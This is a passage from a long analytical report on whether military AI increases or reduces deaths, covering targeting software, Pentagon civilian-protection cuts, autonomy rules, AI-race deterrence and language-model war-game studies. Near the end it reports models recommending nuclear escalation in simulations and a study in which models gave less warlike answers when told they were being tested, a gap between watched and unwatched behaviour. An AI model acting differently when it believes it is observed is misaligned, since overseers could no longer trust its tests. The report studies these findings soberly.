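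Both descriptions could be true. Software may correctly identify a fighter's home, and the bomb may hit it exactly, but the fighter's family and neighbours will still die if he is in bed. Such precision reduces civilian deaths only when commanders use it to choose a safer moment or a smaller bomb. The testimony about 20-second approvals is good evidence that human checks can become a formality, although it comes from an anonymous source describing his own practice. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would have died without AI. Israel might have bombed fewer places because it had fewer targets, or it might have bombed whole districts with less information.

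### Drones and the deaths of soldiers in Ukraine

The studies and cases so far count civilian deaths, but in Ukraine AI also affects how many soldiers die. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and loses control if the enemy jams the radio link. With AI guidance, the pilot can mark a target and let software steer the drone the rest of the way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 drones hit their targets without AI guidance and 50 do with it. If each hit kills one soldier, 100 drones kill 50 people instead of 20. An army could save money by launching only 40 drones to get the original 20 hits, but in a long war against a larger enemy it will probably launch as many as it can build, so more enemy soldiers die. The army's own losses may fall because drones can hold ground that would otherwise need infantry, but the enemy can use the same technology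 against it. Whether total deaths rise or fall depends on whether the drones also shorten the war or prevent attacks. Nobody has published a count that separates the effect of AI guidance from that of cheap drones in general.

The evidence on target recognition in Ukraine is also mixed. After Russia's invasion in 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version of Maven to help find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. A US commander called the war "our laboratory". Snow, trees and decoys often interfere with the software. In Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says that the Minab school strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

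### Why nobody has isolated the effect

benvanroo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, compares military AI with driverless cars. When a human driver hits a self-driving Tesla, the headlines are about the Tesla, though human error causes almost all of the 38,000 road deaths in America each year. He thinks people blame AI for Minab in the same way and fail to measure the lives that precision saves. He is right that a fair test has to count harm avoided as well as harm done. But researchers can compare cars because companies and governments record crashes and the miles driven. For airstrikes, the corresponding records are secret or do not exist. Central Command could not say whether AI had helped to select a target even after it had investigated the death.

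It is hard to tell from the Iran war whether AI raised or lowered deaths, because Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. That would leave no group of similar strikes without the software to compare them with. An older war would not be a good comparison either, because the targets, weapons, defences and rules of engagement were all different.

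A few disasters also account for most of the deaths, which makes averages unstable. During seven weeks in 2025, US forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of northern Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted that three attacks had killed civilians: 80 at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five in Sanaa. Two attacks caused 148 of the 153 acknowledged deaths. Airwars itself found at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents. Software that prevented many small errors could still appear to make a campaign deadlier if it failed to prevent one such disaster.

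In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so nobody can use its figures to extend the Somalia comparison to the record number of strikes in 2026.

An armed force could make a much better test possible by keeping, for every proposed target, the kind of records needed to determine AI's part in the Minab strike. Independent investigators could then work out how many people each attack killed without knowing which attacks had involved AI.

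Researchers could also run the software on old imagery from attacks whose results are known. If it flagged the civilian sites that human planners had missed, and did not recommend striking many others, it would probably make individual strikes safer. This test would not show whether the software changes the number of strikes. To measure that, an armed force could introduce the software at some headquarters a year before others, while keeping the same rules and missions everywhere. If strikes rose only at the headquarters that had it, the software would be the likely cause. Commanders might reasonably refuse to withhold a useful tool from troops in danger, but large organisations often introduce software in stages anyway.

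### Image recognition and language models

Almost none of this evidence concerns frontier models. If the Somalia study, the Barisha attack and the strike that killed al-Rawi involved AI at all, it was Maven's image-recognition software, and all three came before Claude became available on classified networks in November 2024. AI-guided drones use narrow software to follow a target, and Lavender scores people by their apparent connections.

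Results for image recognition do not carry over to language models, because the two fail differently. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the vehicle inside it. But if a language model summarises 50 intelligence reports and leaves out the fact, found in only one of them, that a building is now a clinic, the summary will probably still sound sensible, and the analyst may have to read all 50 to notice the omission. A language model can also do useful checks that image recognition cannot, such as the web search that might have found the Minab school. Tests of language models in simulated crises mostly concern escalation and provide little evidence of how often a model would identify the wrong building.

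No published count for the Iran war separates Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven. The only figure for what language models add is the anonymous official's claim that they made targeting five times faster. If an army used all of that speed to make more attacks, deaths per attack would have to fall by 80% to keep total deaths unchanged. But an army would run short of missiles and crews long before it made five times as many attacks, so a much smaller drop might be enough.

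## Which rules and staff decide whether military AI costs fewer lives?

A headquarters can use the same targeting software with or without staff assigned to find out who lives beside the target. The Pentagon started hiring people for this work in 2022, but it had cut most of them by the time the Iran war began. Its main rule on autonomy covers weapons but largely leaves out the software that proposes targets.

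### What the civilian harm programme did

In August 2021 a US missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. A year later the Pentagon published a plan for civilian harm mitigation, which covers the staff, planning and inquiries intended to prevent civilian deaths in military operations and to learn from those that occur. The plan built on work that began during Trump's first presidency. The Pentagon was to complete the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions by September 2025, according to its internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026).

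ProPublica reports that around 200 people worked on the programme, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, counts more than 160 hires by the end of 2024. ProPublica's higher figure may include existing Pentagon staff.

Before an attack, some of these staff mapped where civilians lived and which services they depended on. If planners wanted to destroy a bridge, the map might show that it carried the water main to a hospital. Staff were also supposed to update the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Red teams, whose job is to argue against a plan, looked for signs that a supposed target was something else. After an attack, other staff assessed reports of civilian deaths and passed on the lessons.

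The mapping and the red teams should mainly reduce deaths per attack, though they also prevent some attacks by removing false targets from the list. Inquiries can help only in later attacks.

There are good reasons to expect this work to save lives. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Red teams are meant to catch such mistakes. The research also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed civilians less often. This suggests that taking more care to protect civilians need not make missions less successful, though better intelligence could have produced both improvements.

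Nobody has measured how many lives the programme saved. In March 2024 Congress's audit office recommended that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effects, but the Pentagon did not agree to do so. The programme's defenders have therefore had to rely on officials' judgement. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. General Dan Caine, the country's most senior military officer, told the Senate in writing before taking the post that commanders saw "positive impacts" from it.

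Critics of the programme say that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Much of the programme did carry out existing duties. Lawfare, for example, links it to the obligation to take all feasible precautions. But analysts also need enough time to verify targets, and the duty to verify them does not provide it.

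### The cuts

The programme had problems before Trump returned to office. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to say which office was responsible for each action. Testers found the new database of civilian harm unusable. Even so, the inspector general judged in February 2025 that seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete and the other four partly complete.

That month the Pentagon's policy office and the Army separately proposed abolishing the centre or shrinking it drastically. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but many commands had stopped work anyway and the Army had stopped paying for the database. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre remains open because federal law requires the Pentagon to operate it.

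Central Command's civilian protection team fell from ten people to one. Admiral Cooper, the commander, gave that figure, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may have been larger during the war.

In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that carrying out the plan would require $72.8 million, about 3% of the $2.3 billion it has since requested for Maven and a related system. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and the Pentagon's 2027 request appears to contain no dedicated money for the programme.

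Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, told the inspector general that the department was still obeying the law because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires the official and the centre to carry out specific tasks. The inspector general's argument is stronger, since an office can have staff and still be unable to do its work.

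Central Command did little to investigate after attacks. Cooper told senators that his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that his team had spent the weekend on them, and that only the Minab school strike matched a US attack. A weekend may be enough time to compare reports with strike records, but it is hardly enough to find witnesses or examine damage. In May Cooper knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, in a campaign that had used 13,629 munitions.

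It is harder to show that the cuts caused deaths. ProPublica reports that the administration also lowered the level at which officers could authorise lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, which could have increased deaths even if every specialist had stayed. Former staff say that planning for an Iran campaign would have led them to map civilian sites months in advance. That might have saved the children in Minab, but the Pentagon's wrong entry for their school went uncorrected even in the programme's best-staffed year.

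Staff need to be employed and to have access to operations. The centre said in its annual report that it advised Central Command on assessing reports of civilian harm during the 2025 campaign in Yemen. A serving defence official told The Intercept that the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine strikes from that campaign. Both accounts may be accurate, because the centre could have given general advice without seeing the details of individual attacks.

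### Can AI do the missing work?

The centre has worked on two software tools. One adds a layer to Maven that shows information about civilians on the map commanders use to plan operations. A serving defence official called it a "better layer of protection". The other is a prototype assistant that combines the Army's AI platform with the centre's knowledge of civilian harm. During an Army exercise, a version linked to Maven helped staff validate information about civilians in 97% less time.

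At that rate, ten hours of work would take 18 minutes. The figure measures speed at one task in one exercise, and the report does not give the assistant's error rate. It says that the tool frees staff for other tasks, not that AI will replace the specialists who left. But when a command has lost nine of its ten specialists, AI will probably do part of their work, whatever its designers intended.

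The assistant seems best suited to work before an attack, such as comparing a target with records of nearby schools. It is less useful for inquiries that depend on interviewing people. The centre helped Central Command with its first interview of a harmed person under the programme, including advice on questioning someone who had been through trauma. Software also cannot learn much from past mistakes if nobody records them, and the Pentagon abandoned the database meant to hold those records.

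### Does the process matter more than the AI?

Crootof, a law professor, argues that the main problem is how the Pentagon chooses targets, more than its use of AI. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. She writes that operators in that strike and the 2021 Kabul strike took ambiguous information as confirmation of a legitimate target. She thinks such mistakes will happen with or without AI if the process is careless, and that a careful process can catch many of the errors AI introduces.

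Hudson, a political analyst, argues that AI can spread bad information faster, and that a person with only seconds to consider a final recommendation is not exercising independent judgement. Crootof agrees with much of this. She writes that AI can increase the number of targets each operator engages and magnify old sources of error, and she thinks this makes the design of the process more important.

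A rough calculation shows how the pace of targeting affects the number of analysts needed. Suppose it takes an analyst six hours to map the civilians around one target, and analysts work 12 hours a day. One analyst can then check two targets a day, and ten can check 20. The Iran war's early average of about 340 targets a day would have required 170 analysts. If AI cut the time for the whole job by 97%, to about 11 minutes, five analysts could keep up. One analyst could check about 67 targets a day, a fifth of the total.

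The six hours are invented, and the real 97% saving applied only to validating information. But a process that works well for 20 targets a day can fail at 340, even if the procedure stays the same. Crootof is right to intervene in the process, provided that the changes include a limit on pace. For example, a commander could refuse to approve any planned target until someone had assessed the civilians around it, with an exception for urgent threats such as a missile crew about to fire. That would reduce deaths per attack, and also the number of attacks whenever the staff could not keep up.

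Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". After credible evidence of grave civilian harm, an armed force would suspend the AI system in comparable missions, allow an independent review and publicly explain the system's role. He reports that the Red Cross similarly recommends reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability, safety or legality. Those recommendations do not bind any armed force.

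Such a rule would affect both the number of attacks and the deaths per attack. But if staff make more mistakes without the software, suspending it would lead to more deaths, and an enemy could invent casualties to trigger a suspension. Keeping the software running while people recheck every target by hand would avoid some of this risk. Neither version has a track record showing whether it saves lives.

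### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise by deciding beforehand where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, without a person having to approve each shot.

The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more instructions from its operators.

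These requirements should reduce deaths per attack by keeping unreliable weapons out of use, and the reviews may also delay some attacks by delaying the weapons. No one has published a count of the weapons the reviews rejected or the accidents they prevented, so there is no direct evidence that the directive has saved lives.

The January 2023 version of the directive still applied in July 2026. That month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the directive's phrase about human judgement still lacked a clear definition. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), also from July, pointed to continuing disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

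Those gaps matter less for decision-support systems, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. A missile that chooses its own target may need two rounds of senior approval. Software that puts a building on a list of possible targets needs neither if an officer then selects the building and fires an ordinary missile at it, even though an error in either system can kill the same people.

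The Pentagon has meanwhile been expanding both kinds of AI. In June 2026 it updated its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger future role, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials were working to a timetable for it.

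### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee tried to close the gap for decision support in its version of the 2027 defence bill, which it approved 44 to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. According to Hudson, the bill would make the Pentagon extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations or the choice of munition. Air & Space Forces Magazine also says the proposal would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

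The policy would cover the main reported use of frontier models in the Iran war, and it could reduce deaths per attack if it led to better testing and checking. But it does not set a minimum time for reviewing a target or stop the use of a system after a disaster.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would put the phrase about human judgement into law, so the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting its own directive. It would
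 require that operators can supervise a system and intervene, and that the system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. In a case like Minab, such records could show whether software had introduced an error or only repeated one.

The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. That could lead to more attacks, even if each one became safer. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check the systems, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

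The Senate proposal would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would affect the chance and scale of a large war. The ban would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit that in a separate bill.

None of this had become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had drawn from the House and Senate bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had published separate versions that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. The committees' proposals on AI targeting will bind the Pentagon only if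 they are in the text that becomes law.

### What governments have agreed

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced even fewer binding rules. The November 2026 review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The convention that hosts the talks works by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest, as the United States and Russia did here.

A treaty could reduce deaths per attack by banning weapons that cannot reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. It might also make a large war less likely if it kept opposing machines from starting a fight that no commander had ordered. No such treaty is in force, so there is no evidence of either effect.

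Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

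If both countries kept such a promise, it would probably matter most by making a large war less likely, since it could give leaders a chance to stop a machine's mistake from escalating. But the two countries have not published a definition of human involvement or any way to check it, so either could say it was keeping the promise even if its officers approved each target after a few seconds.

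## Would AI in military hands make large wars more or less likely?

A single war between major powers could kill more people than all the airstrikes in which AI has played a part combined, so even a tiny change in its probability matters. Suppose such a war would kill 50 million people, which is fewer than most estimates for the Second World War. If military AI raised the annual chance of that war by 0.1 percentage points, it would add 50,000 expected deaths a year, and an equal reduction would prevent the same number.

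Organised violence killed about 244,600 people worldwide in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). The invented change of 0.1 points would equal about a fifth of that total. To kill 50,000 people in one year through targeting errors, armed forces would have to repeat the Minab school strike about 320 times.

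Major powers have not fought each other on the scale of the Second World War since 1945. If the chance of such a war had been 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would have been about 45%. At 1.1% it would have been about 41%, so researchers cannot use the historical record to distinguish between the two rates. The dispute therefore rests on arguments about how governments behave, plus a few experiments with language models.

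The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since the Uppsala count began in 1946. One of the eight was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. The figures don't link the rise to AI, but it means there are more conflicts that AI could help contain or enlarge.

### How AI could prevent a war

The case for military AI rests mainly on deterrence. A government that expects an attack to fail, or to bring losses it would not accept, will probably not launch one. Dario Amodei has made a version of this case in two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, use it for military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that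 would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. An AI company would profit from this policy, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

AI could strengthen deterrence. Software that sorts satellite images might reveal troops gathering near a border weeks before an invasion, giving the defender time to mobilise. Cheap AI-guided drones could inflict heavy losses on a force landing on a defended coast. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that AI can speed up commanders' decisions and improve their "quality and accuracy". Better information could also prevent a war that neither side wants, for instance by keeping one government from mistaking another's military exercise for the start of an attack.

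If a war came anyway, superior AI might end it sooner, with fewer deaths. But governments also start wars because they expect to win quickly, and AI could give that confidence to an attacker as easily as to a defender. Deterrence also requires the other side to know what it would face. A government can display its missiles, but it can hardly demonstrate its software's capabilities without helping the enemy counter them.

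The argument is strongest for a country that uses AI to make itself hard to invade. It is weaker for the clear lead that Amodei describes, because a rival cannot know that the leader will use its superiority only for defence.

### Why a race could end in war

RAND, a US research organisation, has built a mathematical model of the race to AGI in which each country decides whether to speed up by weighing the benefits of being first against the risks it perceives. A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why countries might race even when racing harms them all.

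Suppose a country gains 10 points for being first, loses 10 for being second, and gets nothing for a tie. Each country that speeds up also cuts corners on safety, which makes both countries lose r points. Speeding up improves a country's position by 10 points whatever its rival does, moving it either from a tie to first place or from second place to a tie. If r is 3, both countries speed up, and each ends up 6 points worse off than if neither had. If r is 12, neither does.

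The outcome depends on how much risk leaders think they are taking, and fear of a rival can make them accept a very large risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that officials who dread falling behind might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of an AI system. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

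Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which sells AI planning systems to the Pentagon. They mainly worry about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to come from AI systems that do AI research without human help. If such systems made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A country slightly behind could then fall hopelessly behind before it had time to respond.

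That country might attack while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These precedents show that the temptation is real, but neither attack happened, so governments can resist it.

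*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This gives the leader a reason to hurry and everybody else a reason to stop it before the advantage becomes permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' systems or stealing their best models. Amodei's strategy might therefore make war less likely once the democracies have secured their lead, but more likely while they are still building it.

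Strategists disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes both views. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow one. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries already neglect safety and security in order to keep up. Brundage has the stronger case, because Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, and competition gives each side a reason to hide its progress.

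### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after a surprise attack, so nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might locate the submarines, making the ocean "transparent", find every mobile launcher, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Amodei also raised the threat to submarines in his 2026 essay.

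The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make such an attack reliable. The attacker could never test the whole plan, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. Two would survive on average, and the chance that at least one survives would be about 87%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, the attacker would face an 18% chance of nuclear retaliation. The calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. But a cyberattack that disabled the command network could stop all 200 at once, so the network's isolation is very important.

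But fear of an attack can cause a war even if the attack isn't feasible. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that expects to lose its deterrent soon may strike first. It might also put its missiles on higher alert or let junior commanders launch them, and either step would make an accidental war more likely. Fearon's argument is therefore reassuring about what AI can do to a well-prepared nuclear power, but much less so about what a frightened government might do.

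### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers can restrain one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect them to sabotage its project. The measures range from spying and secret tampering with a model's training to open cyberattacks on data centres, then missile strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. They say this is already the default situation, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long.

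They propose several ways to keep sabotage from escalating into war. Countries would tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go, build their largest data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack and thinks each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that countries would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

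Mazarr adds that MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence worked during the Cold War because neither side could gain by doing so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI-run research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

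Rejecting MAIM would not remove the incentive for sabotage, because spy agencies will try to penetrate important AI projects whatever scholars recommend. But a public threat to bomb data centres could add to the danger, because the government that made it may feel obliged to carry it out. MAIM would make a large war less likely only if both sides reliably stopped at spying and minor sabotage, and there is no record to show that they would.

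Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each keeps up with the other and makes its own systems harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. If research by AI systems accelerates as abruptly as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, his plan would be much weaker, because such promises are hardest to keep when one side is suddenly about to win.

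In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Attacking a system that can recover quickly achieves little, so resilience should reduce the temptation to strike first. But defenders of MAIM warn that a rival may see heavily protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Protecting many ordinary facilities would probably look less threatening than building one secret, fortified site for the most advanced project.

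### Time to think and the price of going to war

AI could give leaders more or less time to think in a crisis. Suppose they have 20 minutes to respond to a reported missile launch, and their staff need 12 of those to analyse the radar data. If software does the analysis in two minutes, the leaders have 18 minutes to think instead of eight. But if AI also helps the enemy strike so fast that the leaders must respond within five minutes, they have only three minutes to think. Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that slowing down is often useful in a crisis because it allows tempers to cool.

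Robots could also make governments more willing to start wars, as Arkin noted, because voters may object less when fewer soldiers are at risk. This applies mostly to small wars, since a war between nuclear powers would endanger the voters themselves. But a small war can grow into a large one if the country attacked has a nuclear-armed ally.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have tested part of this question by having language models play national leaders. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions. All five models escalated at first, and most escalated to violent or nuclear action in rare cases, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

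Elbaum and Panter reran a version of the 2024 game to see whether users could reduce the escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With ordinary settings, the average score was 6.37. When they made the model's output much less random, the average fell by 48%, to 3.33. When they instead told the model to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, the average fell by 57%, to 2.76, and the model chose no nuclear actions.

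They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The experiment does show that a few words of instruction can greatly change a model's behavior. But it tested only one small model and did not score whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have looked like a success. A user could also write instructions that push the model the other way.

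In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew about the replacement.

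Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the program escalated as an accident. Claude never reached all-out war, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves.

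Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With one, it always used them and won 75% of games. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The design also encouraged aggression. The games had winners and losers, the instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and in some scenarios the opportunity might not come again. A model that played its role faithfully would take risks it might not recommend to a real president.

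*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions instead of a game. It asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis and conflict scenarios, the models could advise a country not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

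This differs so much from Payne's 95% partly because it is a share of single answers, while Payne's figure is a share of whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and from playing to win against an opponent that also escalates.

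The models' answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of those questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

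Drinkall's experiment provides more evidence about how deadly a war might be than about whether it would start. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 took part in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 near the end. These models are now old, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

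Few of these experiments compare models with people. In a 2024 study that Payne summarises, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four exercises, three of them about international tensions. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. They made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in that round.

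### What a simulation can reveal about a real adviser

Even a small effect on real crises would matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nuclear powers face a serious crisis once every ten years, that 2% of such crises lead to a large war, and that the war would kill 50 million people. The yearly chance of war is then 0.2%. If advice from AI raised the share of crises that lead to war from 2% to 3%, the yearly chance would rise to 0.3%, adding 50,000 expected deaths a year. If the advice lowered the share to 1%, it would prevent as many. Researchers would need several thousand realistic trials with the software, and as many without it, to detect a difference that small, and Payne ran only 21 games.

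Simulations are better for comparing models under the same conditions and finding what changes their answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run and diplomacy on the next, a commander should not rely on either answer. Staff can easily test for this by asking the same question several times, and can also check whether the advice changes when they add a deadline or rename the countries.

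However, a model may be less cautious in use than in tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, and all 20 became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on the answers of 17 models without the added sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 models with it. An armed force whose tests are obvious to the model could therefore approve one that gives more warlike advice in a real crisis.

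None of these experiments measures what a commander would do with the advice. An experienced officer might ignore a reckless recommendation that a tired one might accept. Military versions also have their own instructions and access to secret documents, which could make them safer or more dangerous than the public models. Jensen and colleagues call for tests of these complete systems and of how people use them.

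Researchers could directly measure a model's influence on human decisions by putting experienced officers through the same crisis exercise and giving a randomly chosen half advice from the model. They could make some of that advice aggressive and count how often the officers rejected it. The results might not carry over to a real crisis, because officers in an exercise know that nobody will die.

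## How many deaths could civilian uses of advanced AI prevent?

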